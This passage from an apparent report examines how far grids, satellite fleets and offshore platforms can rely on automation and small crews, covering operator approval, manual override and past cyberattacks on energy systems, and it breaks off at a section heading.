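A grid can also lose demand faster than anyone can respond. Data centres may switch to backup power to protect their computers from a grid disturbance. When many do so at once, power stations are suddenly producing more than the grid needs, and frequency and voltage rise.

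In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued its highest level of alert about data centers. Cuthrell (2026) reports in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* that more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load, about the output of a large power station, had dropped off within seconds in some events. Planning studies had not predicted these losses, according to *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. An operator who relies on the usual what-if checks may therefore not know that the grid is exposed to such losses.

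The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), calls for action by grid companies, mostly before any event. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Signals Growing Reliability Focus on Data Centers* (2026) lists some of what NERC expects, including a process for commissioning computational loads, and corrective measures so that losing one doesn't cut off other customers. Grid companies should also set up ways to communicate with data centres and give them instructions. An operator could use these to ask for lower consumption when the grid looks fragile. Once the computers are on backup power, the operator can use them mainly to agree when the computers will return to the grid, a decision that can usually wait for approval.

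### Delay and the last check

Spain's unused shunt reactors are good evidence that waiting for a human can do harm. Connecting one is simple and reversible, and the expert panel recommended automating it. EPRI reports that the French grid company already automates about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

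The Iberian blackout also supports the opposite worry, that fast automation leaves nobody to catch its mistakes. Power Magazine reports that protective equipment disconnected some power stations at voltages they should have withstood. The direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 megawatts to France almost until the end, because operators had earlier fixed its flow to damp the oscillations. Nobody could have approved or vetoed each of these actions in the seconds available, so engineers would have had to catch such errors beforehand, by checking protection settings and testing how the automatic schemes affect one another. A company that automates more of its responses to such fast events needs to do more of this checking and testing.

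Even when an operator has time to approve an action, the approval may be a weak check. EPRI points out that several quick switching actions can outpace the what-if software, so an operator may approve the next one based on an outdated picture of the grid.

A rough calculation shows when requiring an operator's approval is worth the delay. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are right, and the operator catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones. If waiting makes one in ten of the right actions too late, approval prevents 8 mistakes and causes 99 late actions, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than about 12 times as much harm as a late action. During a generation shortage, waiting might make only one right action in 1,000 too late. Approval would then cause about one late action for every 8 mistakes it prevents, and would usually be the better choice.

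Veto mode suits many cases in between if engineers set the veto window by working back from the deadline. For the line that can run overloaded for 15 minutes, detection takes half a minute, and the command and the power stations' response take 5.5 minutes. The software could announce its remedy and wait up to 9 minutes before acting. An operator who is free would have the 6 minutes needed to judge the remedy. One who was busy for the first 6 minutes would have only 3, but the remedy would still go ahead in time. In approval mode, the same delay would make the remedy 3 minutes late.

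Software errors are still a danger in veto mode, and the time allowed for a veto can change. In the Czech incident, software would have had to shorten that time as the overload on V208 grew. Without better data, it would also have had no more information than the dispatchers about which plants had stopped producing.

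## Whether manual override works when it is needed

A manual override is any action a person takes to stop, replace or reverse what the automation is doing. It can fail even when the operator notices a fault in time and sends the right command, because the override depends on its own equipment and people, and the fault may already have made some of them unavailable.

### Five kinds of override

Suppose an AI system controls the voltage on a regional grid by switching reactors at forty unstaffed substations. One night the operator sees it connecting reactors, which lowers the voltage, even though the voltage is already too low. The operator could reject the next action, disable the AI, hand the job to simpler automation, switch the reactors from the control room, or send people to switch them by hand.

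| Override | What must still work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one action | A display of the pending action, authority to refuse it, enough time | The action has already happened, or the AI proposes it again |
| Disable the AI | A stop command that does not pass through the AI, and something to take over | Equipment stays at its last settings while conditions change |
| Fall back to simpler automation | Sensors, current settings, software independent of the AI | The fallback uses the same bad data, or its settings are years old |
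| Command equipment directly | A link to each site, a live display, practised operators and enough of them | The link is down, or the crew can't keep up |
| Send people to the site | Crews, vehicles, open roads, hand controls, a way to talk to the control room | Crews arrive too late, or the equipment has no handle to turn |

Rejecting an action prevents one mistake but leaves the voltage as low as it was. If the operator disables the AI, it can't make further mistakes, but the reactors it has already connected stay connected, because most equipment holds its last setting until somebody changes it. The operator also has to know everything the AI was doing. If the company bought it to control voltage and later had it relieve overloaded lines as well, someone on the night shift must remember to watch the lines.

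Simpler automation is usually the best fallback for a small crew because it adds little work. A regulator with fixed rules can hold each substation near a target voltage, and the operator only has to choose the targets. But the fallback must be independent of the AI, because if both rely on the same faulty sensor, both will make the same error.

Direct command takes far more staff time than supervising automation. The lone operator who answered occasional requests from forty automated sites was busy only half the time. If each of the forty substations needs a two-minute adjustment every half hour, that makes 80 minutes of work every 30 minutes, enough to keep nearly three operators constantly busy. An operator who has rarely done the job by hand will also be slower at it.

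The overrides near the bottom of the table need less software and more people. A company that cuts its crews because the automation works well therefore gives up the overrides most likely to survive a serious failure.

### Why a safe state matters

Platforms and satellites have a safe state, so the operating company can stop the automation first and find out what went wrong afterwards. A grid has no safe state, so an operator who switches off its controller must have someone or something else balance supply and demand.

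Suppose demand is rising by 10 megawatts a minute on a winter morning when an operator disables the software that schedules the power stations. If nothing replaces it, the shortfall reaches 150 megawatts after 15 minutes. The stations' own governors, which raise output when the frequency drops, would cover the gap for a while, but they would be drawing on the reserve that the grid keeps for sudden failures.

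A grid's nearest equivalent to a safe state is a simple fallback that keeps supply and demand balanced while people work out what to do. The American energy regulator FERC (2017) and the reliability body NERC found similar fallbacks when they asked eight grid companies how they would restore power without remote control after a blackout. None needed central software to hold the frequency. In each small "island" of restored grid, one power station would hold it while staff there reported to the control room by phone, and another station could take over if the first one's digital controls failed. If the cause of the blackout was still unknown, some companies would keep the islands separate for longer so that a second failure could not black out the whole area again.

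Other plants fall in between. A wind turbine can keep running under its own controller, which stops it in dangerous winds. This is fine for the turbine, but it works for the grid only until the grid company needs the turbine to change its output. A plant that heats a town can stop its boilers, but in a hard winter that is safe only for some hours, while the homes stay warm.

### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour of each other. They had broken into the companies' networks well beforehand, and they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, and specialists from the SANS Institute. One company, Kyivoblenergo,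 lost 30 substations for three hours. *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from CyOTE, an American programme on industrial cybersecurity, puts the total at over 50 substations.

The attackers then made recovery harder. They loaded malicious firmware onto the converters that connected substations to the control rooms. This damaged the converters beyond repair, so operators could no longer use them to close the breakers remotely. The attackers also erased computers, scheduled backup power supplies to shut down, and made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages.

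The attackers could not disable the substations' hand controls, which dated from Soviet times. Behr and Sobczak report in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that crews used this manual equipment to restore power within six hours. They also report that American grid companies took notice, since modern substations may have less equipment that works without electronics.

This was a favourable case for manual override because the breakers were open but otherwise sound. The work must still have taken a lot of people. If a crew needs an hour and a half per substation, including the drive, it can cover four in six hours, so 50 substations would need 13 crews.

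Remote control took much longer to recover than the power supply. The companies were still running their networks under restrictions two months later, according to a US government report that E-ISAC cites. A company that plans only for the hours without power will therefore underestimate how long it needs extra staff.

### KA-SAT, 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the KA-SAT satellite internet network disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon, which monitored its wind turbines over the network, lost remote access to about 5,800 of them in Germany and other parts of central Europe. Their combined capacity was about 11 gigawatts.

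The turbines kept generating under their own controllers, so no customer lost power because of them. Restoring the connections was slow because technicians had to visit many sites to replace modems. In mid-April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon announced that over 95 per cent of the turbines were back online.

In the meantime, turbines that stopped for a minor fault could not be restarted remotely. A visit to one turbine is routine, but several hundred stopped turbines would have been a serious problem for a service team sized for normal weeks. The wind farms were customers of a network that somebody apparently attacked for other reasons, and a company that checks only its own security would not have found this weakness.

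### Poland, 2025

The attacks of 29 December 2025 hit both unstaffed sites and a staffed plant, so they allow a useful comparison. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes how attackers reached the unstaffed substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. A device called a remote terminal unit sends the substations' measurements to the grid company and carries out the company's commands.

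At most of the farms, the attackers logged in with a default account and loaded corrupted firmware, which made the remote terminal restart endlessly. At others, they deleted the terminal's files. The farms kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped, but this is little evidence of how it would handle an attack on 300.

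The substations typically had a main and a backup communication link, but both relied on the same remote terminal. The attackers had broken these terminals, so the backup links could not help. If each link is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If they also share a terminal that is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the site is unreachable for more than nine and a half hours a year.

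Sending someone to the site would not have solved everything either. At some farms the attackers erased the computer that displays the substation's condition, so a visiting engineer would have found no working screen. In two cases they disabled protection relays. They also gave other network devices new passwords and unreachable addresses to slow the repairs. Engineers presumably had to visit the farms to fix the damage, since they could not repair a terminal over a link that ran through it. It is unclear how long the work took.

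The same attackers tried to erase the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software stopped them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes their more successful attack on a smaller plant serving about 50,000 residents. They got in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that both sites used to communicate with the grid company. At about 7 a.m. they stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system stopped.

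Staff began recovering the plant at about 7:30. They couldn't command the locked controllers, so they reset them to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. No customers lost heat or electricity. The incident happened during one of the coldest European winters for more than a decade, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, so a long stoppage could have been dangerous.

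Maintenance was under way, and the staff wrongly assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, but they acted quickly. The attackers remained on the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the controllers again. The recovery worked because people were on site, they had usable backups, and the remedy for a contractor's error happened to be much the same as the remedy for an attack. If the plant had been unstaffed, an engineer might not have been able to get there within half an hour.

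### Field crews needed rarely and all at once

Suppose again that a company has forty unstaffed sites, and that a crew of two needs four hours for each visit, including the drive. If each site needs a visit every forty days, the company averages one visit a day, which a single crew can easily handle. If an attack disables all forty sites at once, that crew can reach three in a twelve-hour shift and needs two weeks to reach them all.

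Substation batteries shorten the deadline considerably. At the companies FERC studied, the batteries typically powered a substation's equipment for at least eight hours, but full restoration after a widespread blackout could take more than a day, even with remote control. Reaching all 40 sites in eight hours would take 20 crews, or 40 people, for an event that may never happen.

A company is unlikely to employ 38 extra people for this, but it can reduce the number it needs. One of the eight grid companies had sorted its substations into three groups: bases with skilled staff around the clock, sites that crews from the bases would inspect on rounds, and sites they would visit only if necessary. If only ten of the forty sites matter in the first eight hours, five crews are enough. Companies can also train people from other jobs. Some would send construction and line-maintenance workers to read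 meters, so that the few people qualified to switch equipment could move on to the next substation.

All eight companies told FERC that they had enough people. But these were self-assessments, and FERC had sought companies that it regarded as competent and that had experience of hurricanes or blackouts. A company that has since moved to skeleton crews, or one that relies on contractors, might answer differently. Contractors serve several companies, which will all call them at the same time in a large attack.

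Most of the eight companies also expected their crews to struggle with traffic on the way to sites in a blackout, and one had arranged for helicopters. Mobile networks might be overloaded. One company pointed out that fuel for backup generators may be in trucks behind garage doors that need electricity to open.

The control room also needs more people when its screens stop working. If 20 crews each make a three-minute call every half hour, the calls take up an hour of staff time every half hour, and a night crew of two can do nothing else. The companies planned to call in extra operators and someone to organise the incoming readings. Some also used "pinners", who mark the state of each line on a paper diagram with coloured pins. The what-if software fails without live data, so engineers would have to type the readings into a separate model, which one company hoped to update every several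 hours instead of the usual five minutes.

Companies may also have to cut the link themselves to keep attackers out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages them to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. Staffing sites for three months is much harder than staffing them for a night. Covering one post around the clock takes at least 5.4 people, so keeping one person at each of ten substations would take at least 54.

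The Australian Signals Directorate's later advice, *CI Fortify* (2026), includes a sample plan for an imaginary electricity company that isolates its systems in five steps. The first step removes access for people working remotely. A company that relies on an on-call engineer logging in from home would lose that engineer before it had isolated anything else. The agency accepts that complete isolation may be impossible for companies with widely scattered sites, and recommends strong encryption on the links they have to keep.

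### What a credible test includes

A test of manual override should start without warning to the operators. If they know the date, they will charge the phones, read the procedure and perhaps arrange for a colleague to stay late. A manager and a safety observer need to know in advance so that they can call off the test if a real fault occurs.

The testers should remove the AI completely instead of asking the operators to ignore it. Otherwise nobody will discover which manual tools depend on it, such as a voltage display that gets its figures from the AI's server. They should also cut the communications link and its backup. The crew should be the smallest one the company ever schedules at night, without help from anyone who happens to be in the building. On-call staff can take part, but they should start from home.

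Finally, someone should time the recovery, from the trigger until the last site is under control. The company should set a time limit beforehand, based on the time margin or on how long the batteries last, because without one almost any recovery can look like a success.

Doing all this at once on a live grid would be reckless, so companies have to divide the test into parts. They can simulate a blackout on a training simulator with the remote controls switched off. FERC suggests that training staff could then enter each switching step a field crew would perform. Field crews can drive to substations at night and point to the handles they would turn. On a mild night with low demand, operators can disable the AI for one area and let the fallback run it.

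Testing systems a few at a time can miss problems that appear only when everything fails together. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may not reveal every dependency. It also advises keeping a paper copy of the plan, since the electronic one may be on a system that the company has just disconnected. Full tests are easier for companies whose plants have a safe state. An offshore platform, for example, can run the whole test during a planned shutdown, when a mistake does little harm.

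Few companies seem to have practised much of this when FERC asked. Most of the eight had trained operators for a loss of remote control in normal running, but had not included it in their drills for restoring a blacked-out grid. The few that had run such exercises by 2016 found that teamwork was critical, that crews might need security escorts, and that people who rarely read substation meters needed refresher training. Having crews practise filling in the forms for recording readings led to better forms. FERC gives no recovery times, so the drills don't show whether the companies would have recovered before their batteries ran out.

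Pressure to rehearse has grown since then. In May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA announced its own version of CI Fortify. It isn't binding, but in its summary, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators and insurers to treat it as a baseline. The guidance asks companies to assume that phones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already be inside. It also asks them to rehearse replacing components or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

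A few successful drills are weak evidence that an override is reliable. An override that fails one time in ten still has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row. Few companies will run even ten full tests in a decade, so they will learn more from how long each step took than from whether the crew passed. If the first crew took three hours to reach its substation, for example, the company knows it has to station people closer or fit larger batteries.

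## Satellite fleets run by small teams

Satellite companies have handed most routine decisions to software, even though no crew can reach a satellite to operate it by hand. Small teams now look after hundreds of spacecraft. Their experience is some of the best evidence that very small crews can work, but their success depends partly on conditions that a power grid does not have.

### Decisions that software now makes

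Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth's land every day, used to have pairs of operators working day and night to watch every contact with its SkySat satellites. *How to Effectively Operate 100's of Satellites* (McGill, 2022) describes the software that replaced these operators. It schedules contacts with ground stations, sends commands, and collects pictures and health data. During each contact, it also checks the satellite's event log and compares its readings with set limits.

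If the software finds one known fault and more than two minutes of contact remain, it sends a prepared remedy, such as switching a unit off and on again, and checks the result. If the remedy fails, it puts the satellite into safe mode. It does the same when it finds several faults at once, which is sensible because a remedy written for one fault may be wrong for a combination.

Planet's Dove satellites, which are smaller than the SkySats, made more than 2,000 passes over ground stations a day in 2018, according to *Too many satellites to operate* (Flores Pozo and Fukuzato, 2018). Engineers used statistics to find satellites that behaved differently from others in the same group, rather than looking at each one in turn, and the daily check took a couple of hours. This comparison would miss a fault that affects a whole group equally, so Planet also has alerts based on figures for the whole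 fleet.

By 2026 Planet had adapted the Doves' fault-response tools for the SkySats, and the average time to recover from a fault had fallen by 20 per cent. The gain was modest, but the older SkySat software could already handle some faults by itself.

Planet has also automated the approval of manoeuvres. *A Continuous Low-Thrust Maneuver Automation System for Electric Propulsion LEO Satellite Operations* (Mascolo, Thawer and Paul, 2025) describes a program, the "maneuver approver", that checks each planned manoeuvre against a list of safety conditions before the satellite may carry it out. Planet's earlier system stopped manoeuvring until a dangerous close approach had passed. Its newest satellites fly too low to wait for long, so the software looks for a different manoeuvre that also reduces the collision risk.

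### How a Starlink satellite avoids a collision

SpaceX's internet network, Starlink, has more than 10,000 satellites. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and other NASA and SpaceX staff, explains how these satellites avoid other objects.

SpaceX sends each satellite's predicted path to a US Space Force squadron, which compares it with the paths of all catalogued objects every eight hours. The squadron returns a message for each object that will pass through a large volume around the satellite. Because the volume is large, the messages also cover objects that the satellite might meet if it changed course. SpaceX then uploads the messages to the satellite.

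About every ten minutes, the satellite's software recalculates the satellite's position and looks 48 hours ahead. If the satellite is going to drift out of its assigned box, the software plans a manoeuvre to prevent it. The software then checks the resulting path against the uploaded messages. If the collision risk is too high, it changes the path and checks again until it finds a safe one. The satellite then sends the new plan to the ground. Twelve hours before a manoeuvre, the plan is locked, and only the collision-avoidance part of the software can change it.

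In advance, people choose the risk threshold and agree with other operators on whose satellites will move. Under an agreement with NASA, for example, SpaceX's satellites make all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to those plans.

This works less well when both satellites belong to automated fleets that change their plans at short notice. Neither fleet can get the other's new plan in time, so the satellites could manoeuvre into each other. Hejduk and colleagues designed a faster shared screening service to prevent this. They planned to test it in 2024 on Starlink and four NASA satellites, supervised by people who could switch it off.

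### Approving 47 manoeuvres an hour

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, according to figures that SpaceX (2026) filed with the US Federal Communications Commission. That is an average of about 1,138 a day, or one every 76 seconds.

If an operator had to approve each manoeuvre and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would keep about eight operators constantly busy. Keeping each operator busy less than 70 per cent of the time would take 12 on duty, and so about 65 on the payroll. If each review took an hour, SpaceX would need more than 350 on the payroll. It could perhaps afford 65, but they would not be a small crew, and the software might revise a plan while an operator was still reading it.

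Operators' approval of each manoeuvre would be a weak safeguard. SpaceX's satellites move when the calculated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the industry norm is 1 in 10,000. At SpaceX's threshold, only about one manoeuvre in 3.3 million prevents a collision. An operator reviewing six an hour would have to work for more than 300 years, on average, to see one. Few people could keep checking carefully under those conditions.

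SpaceX could make fewer manoeuvres by adopting the industry's usual threshold for manoeuvring, which is more than 300 times higher, but its satellites would then accept more risk. Automation makes the lower threshold practical because a false alarm uses some fuel but none of an operator's time. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Pultarova (2026) quotes Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space-safety association, complaining that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because nobody can predict air drag well. A ship's crew would soon learn to ignore alarms this unreliable, but software keeps responding to them.

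Small collision risks can add up to a large one over many manoeuvres. Hugh Lewis, a space-sustainability researcher, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink may reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. On those figures, the chance of at least one collision would be 63 per cent. Lewis's risk estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the satellites now start to move when the risk reaches 3 in 10 million. If that were the risk left after each manoeuvre, the chance of at least one collision would still be considerable, at 26 per cent.

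SpaceX also argues that human approval would take too long. *Stargaze* describes a close approach in late 2025, when another company's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning and cut the distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system, which uses the star-tracking sensors on its own satellites, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour. The company says this response might have failed if it had needed human approval. That is doubtful in a single case, because an on-call engineer who needs 30 minutes to log in and understand the problem would probably have had time. The faster tracking mattered more than the lack of human approval, because a screening every eight hours could have missed the change.

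Other organisations still consult people about collision avoidance. Ravi, Frueh and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, surveyed five organisations with two to seven analysts each, and three always had someone on call. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) explains why in *Collision avoidance*: a wrong decision could destroy a satellite, while unnecessary manoeuvres use fuel and interrupt its work.

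People are not a very consistent check, however, so whether a satellite moves could depend on who is on call. Ravi and colleagues gave six analysts the same 30 close approaches. One analyst would have moved the satellite once and another 17 times. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, and the most reluctant analyst used a threshold ten times higher than the norm. But even without that analyst, the number of manoeuvres ranged from 5 to 17.

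The researchers also trained an AI model on simulated cases. In tests it missed about 7 per cent of the collisions and wrongly flagged about 18 per cent of the near misses. Half of the test cases were collisions, but real collisions are extremely rare, so nearly all of its warnings in real use would be false. A fixed threshold like SpaceX's has the advantage that engineers can predict what the satellite will do.

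SpaceX's staff still have to deal with other companies, which they did hundreds of times in the six months, or between one and six times a day. Some companies share no contact details, and some send physically impossible predictions of their satellites' paths. Dealing with these companies is useful work for a small team because fixing a few sources can remove much of the load, as it can with the most frequent alarms in a control room. Ten objects caused 13,541 of the manoeuvres, and seven of the ten belonged to two companies.

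### How many people the fleets need

The best-known staffing figures come from Planet. In a study of several fleets for the German Aerospace Center, Pizzuto and Ziegler report that the number of operators per SkySat satellite fell from 8 in 2013 to 0.8 in 2018. Manual work across the fleet fell from 16 person-hours a day to 3.

The ratio of operators to satellites also falls when a company launches more satellites, so this drop does not mean that nine out of ten operators lost their jobs. By the end of 2017 Planet had 13 SkySats, so 0.8 operators per satellite meant about ten people. Ten people working 40 hours a week provide about 57 person-hours a day, and the manual work took a twentieth of that. They presumably spent the rest on other work, such as preparing new satellites and writing software.

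Iridium, which runs a satellite phone network, took about six years to move from round-the-clock shifts to office hours. Pizzuto and Ziegler estimate that in 1997 it had 26 people planning the satellites' activities and 17 analysing their orbits. Staff then wrote more than 600 scripts for routine tasks and a program to coordinate the scripts. The company merged the two teams and cut their routine work by 90 per cent, while running 66 satellites. That figure covers only planning and orbit analysis, so it does not mean Iridium needed 90 per cent fewer people overall.

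The Doves needed even fewer people per satellite. Eight engineers ran the fleet in 2018. *Closing the Satellite Operations Loop with Automation via Autobot* (Choi, 2019) reports a team of nine a year later, split between San Francisco and Berlin. McGill reports that daily monitoring of the Doves later fell from about four hours to 30 minutes, and that the SkySat team stopped working night shifts.

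These figures are rough guides at best. Companies seldom publish the size of their teams, so Pizzuto and Ziegler estimated some team sizes from descriptions of shifts. They had only a few data points for each fleet, and one of their three main examples is an unnamed company whose figures were projections made before its launches. They left the Doves out of their forecasts because Planet's own papers were inconsistent. Their measure also treats simple and complicated satellites as the same amount of work.

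It is also unclear who counts as an operator. Planet's engineers take turns on call for a week at a time and write software between faults, though McGill admits that unexpected faults take time away from the software work. A grid company that copied the ratio but hired people only to watch screens would have nobody to improve the automation. The ratio also leaves out people at other organisations, such as the Space Force squadron that tracks other objects for Starlink's avoidance process.

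It also takes years to get down to a small team. For a planned fleet of 330 navigation satellites, launched at about the same rate as the internet company OneWeb's, Pizzuto and Ziegler forecast a team of 284 people in the first year, 92 in the third and 26 in the tenth. Using only the unnamed company's figures, they forecast 113 in the first year. The early figures are therefore very uncertain, but both forecasts start with a large team because engineers have to launch satellites, run them and automate the work at the same time.

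### A missed message and a failed network

On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. A few days earlier, SpaceX had decided not to move its own satellite because the risk of collision was 1 in 50,000. The risk then rose to 1 in 1,000, ten times the industry norm. ESA sent further messages, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept the operator from seeing them, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*.

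SpaceX had switched off Starlink's automatic avoidance on this satellite, which was testing its thrusters in an unusually low orbit. A person therefore had to handle this exceptional case over a public holiday weekend, relying on a single paging system. ESA's controllers prevented any harm because they were also watching and could move their own satellite. If each operator had relied on the other to act, the same bug could have been much more serious. SpaceX and ESA agreed afterwards that coordinating by email would not work for much larger fleets.

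A failure on 24 July 2025 affected far more people. It took down Starlink's network for about two and a half hours, and ISPreview called it one of the network's biggest disruptions. Starlink had more than 6 million users in roughly 140 countries and territories, according to Daily Maverick (2025). SpaceX blamed the failure of internal software services that run the core network, and Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) reports that the satellites were not the cause.

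Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025) reports that the fleet had roughly 8,000 satellites at the time. Measured in satellite-hours, losing service from all of them for two and a half hours equals losing one satellite for more than two years. The ratio of satellites to operators does not reflect the risk of this kind of failure, because spare satellites cannot replace software that they all depend on. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), based on network measurements, found that connections returned gradually and in no clear regional pattern, as one would expect when complex control software restarts.

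Neither incident proves that SpaceX had too few people. A larger crew would also have missed the Aeolus messages if it had relied on the same paging system, and extra operators could not have repaired the network's software unless they knew how it worked.

### What satellites have that grids lack

Satellite fleets suit small crews partly because many of the satellites are similar. Planet's engineers can write one fix for a fault and use it on a hundred Dove satellites, and they can spot a faulty one by comparing it with the others. Grid substations differ in age, equipment and position in the network, so an engineer has to adapt both the fix and the comparison to each site.

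A fleet can also tolerate the loss of one satellite. When SpaceX expects reliability problems, it removes the affected satellites from orbit, including many that would never have failed. Grid companies also plan to survive the loss of any one line, but their operators then have to adjust the grid before something else fails.

Satellites can affect one another too. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) tracked Starlink satellites as they dodged outside objects and found that one such manoeuvre could lead to as many as 41 more within the fleet. Software can plan these extra manoeuvres hours ahead, whereas a cascade on a grid may leave only seconds to respond.

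Safe mode is probably the greatest advantage, because it lets an engineer leave an overnight fault until morning. But a whole fleet cannot wait as long as one satellite can. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated how soon two satellites would pass within ten metres of each other if every satellite in low orbit stopped manoeuvring, for instance after a severe solar storm. The average time fell from 164 days in 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025. At the 2025 figure, the chance of such a pass in the first 24 hours is about 17 per cent. Some of these passes would be near misses rather than collisions. Still, a company that relies on safe mode for single faults needs another plan for a fault that disables the whole fleet.

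A grid has no safe mode, but some of the equipment connected to it resembles a satellite fleet. A company with several hundred identical wind turbines can compare them with one another, let one stand idle overnight and send a technician in the morning. It could reasonably adopt Planet's methods, and perhaps staff its operations the same way. The control room that balances the grid could also use Planet's automatic health checks, but it would still need people on shift at night.

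## Offshore platforms controlled from land

Like a satellite, an offshore platform can shut itself down until help arrives. But people have to go out and maintain it, and both the journey and the work are dangerous. The safety of a platform without a crew therefore depends on how much maintenance it needs as well as how well people monitor it.

### Three Norwegian platforms

"Unmanned" and "remotely operated" can mean different things. Oseberg H has no permanent crew, and its operators work at the Oseberg Field Centre, a group of crewed platforms about seven minutes away by helicopter, rather than on land. Valemon has people aboard only part of the time. Ivar Aasen has a full crew, and only its control room operators moved ashore.

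| | Oseberg H | Valemon | Ivar Aasen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 40 minutes by helicopter from Bergen | More than 150 km from Bergen | 175 km off the west coast |
| People aboard | None between visits | About 17, for two weeks in six | About 70 before the move, four fewer after it |
| Control room | Oseberg Field Centre, offshore | Sandsli, in Bergen | Trondheim, about 650 km away |
| If contact fails | Unclear from public accounts | Automatic shutdown | Trained staff aboard can take over |

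Valemon's two communication routes are separate from the company's other networks. Oseberg H has an umbilical, a bundle of lines that usually carries power and signals. Ivar Aasen depends less on its link because Aker BP built identical control rooms on the platform and in Trondheim. *Taking the next step in offshore digitalization* (Hooper, 2023) describes a trial with both rooms in 2017 and 2018, after which the company kept the offshore one ready for use. Hooper works for Siemens Energy, which supplied the control system. Moving control to Trondheim took very few people out of danger. Havtil (2018) found a breach of the rules in the emergency shutdown system and weaknesses in the communication and emergency analyses, but approved the move that November.

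Norwegian offshore workers typically spend two weeks aboard and four at home, so a permanently crewed platform needs three teams. Valemon needs only one, which is why its owner expected to save two shifts. It also relies on a crewed neighbour, Kvitebjørn. In the plan that Gjertsen presented, Kvitebjørn's crew would approve work permits, manage emergencies and send a team of five for urgent repairs. Running Valemon therefore takes more people than the two operators in Bergen.

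### Designing for absence

*Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Nielsen, 2016) sorted such platforms into five types for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate. The hours are estimates for mature platforms with about ten wells and exclude work on the wells.

| Type | Equipment | Typical visits | Maintenance aboard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helideck, large crane, fire-water system, some processing | Weekly to almost daily | – |
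| 1 | Helideck and crane, no fire-water system | Every 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 hours |
| 2 | Small crane, no helideck | Every 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 hours |
| 3 | No crane, helideck or shelter | Every 6–24 months | Under 500 hours |
| 4 | One or two wells on a small deck | Twice a week to every two weeks | – |

An "unmanned" platform may have visitors almost every day. Even type 4 platforms, the simplest, get frequent visits, because they are usually close to shore and their designers had little reason to avoid the trips.

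Designers reduce the work mainly by leaving equipment out. Safety equipment needs regular checks, so adding it can mean sending more people to the platform. Nielsen recommends cutting fire-water systems to a minimum and having visitors bring their own extinguishers and life rafts. Corrosion-resistant metals need less inspection and painting, and crews can replace a broken module instead of repairing it on the spot. Designers also leave out most backup equipment and buy very reliable single units instead.

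Oseberg H follows this approach closely. It has no living quarters, helideck or processing equipment, and maintenance crews board it by gangway from a vessel. According to Offshore Engineer's *Unmanned Platform Starts Production at Oseberg Vestflanken 2*, Equinor planned one or two maintenance campaigns a year. The part of the platform above its supporting frame weighs 1,100 tonnes, compared with 10,000 tonnes for Valemon, which separates gas, condensate and water on board.

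A platform with nobody aboard also needs a shutdown system that works when the main controls have failed. Aker BP told the regulator that the process shutdown functions on its new Yggdrasil platforms do not use the process controls or the subsea sensors. Simplifying a platform can reduce this independence. Nielsen found that one computer typically handles emergency shutdown, fire and gas detection and remote control on types 1 to 3. This leaves less to maintain, but a single fault could disable both the controls and the protection.

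### How much simplification helps

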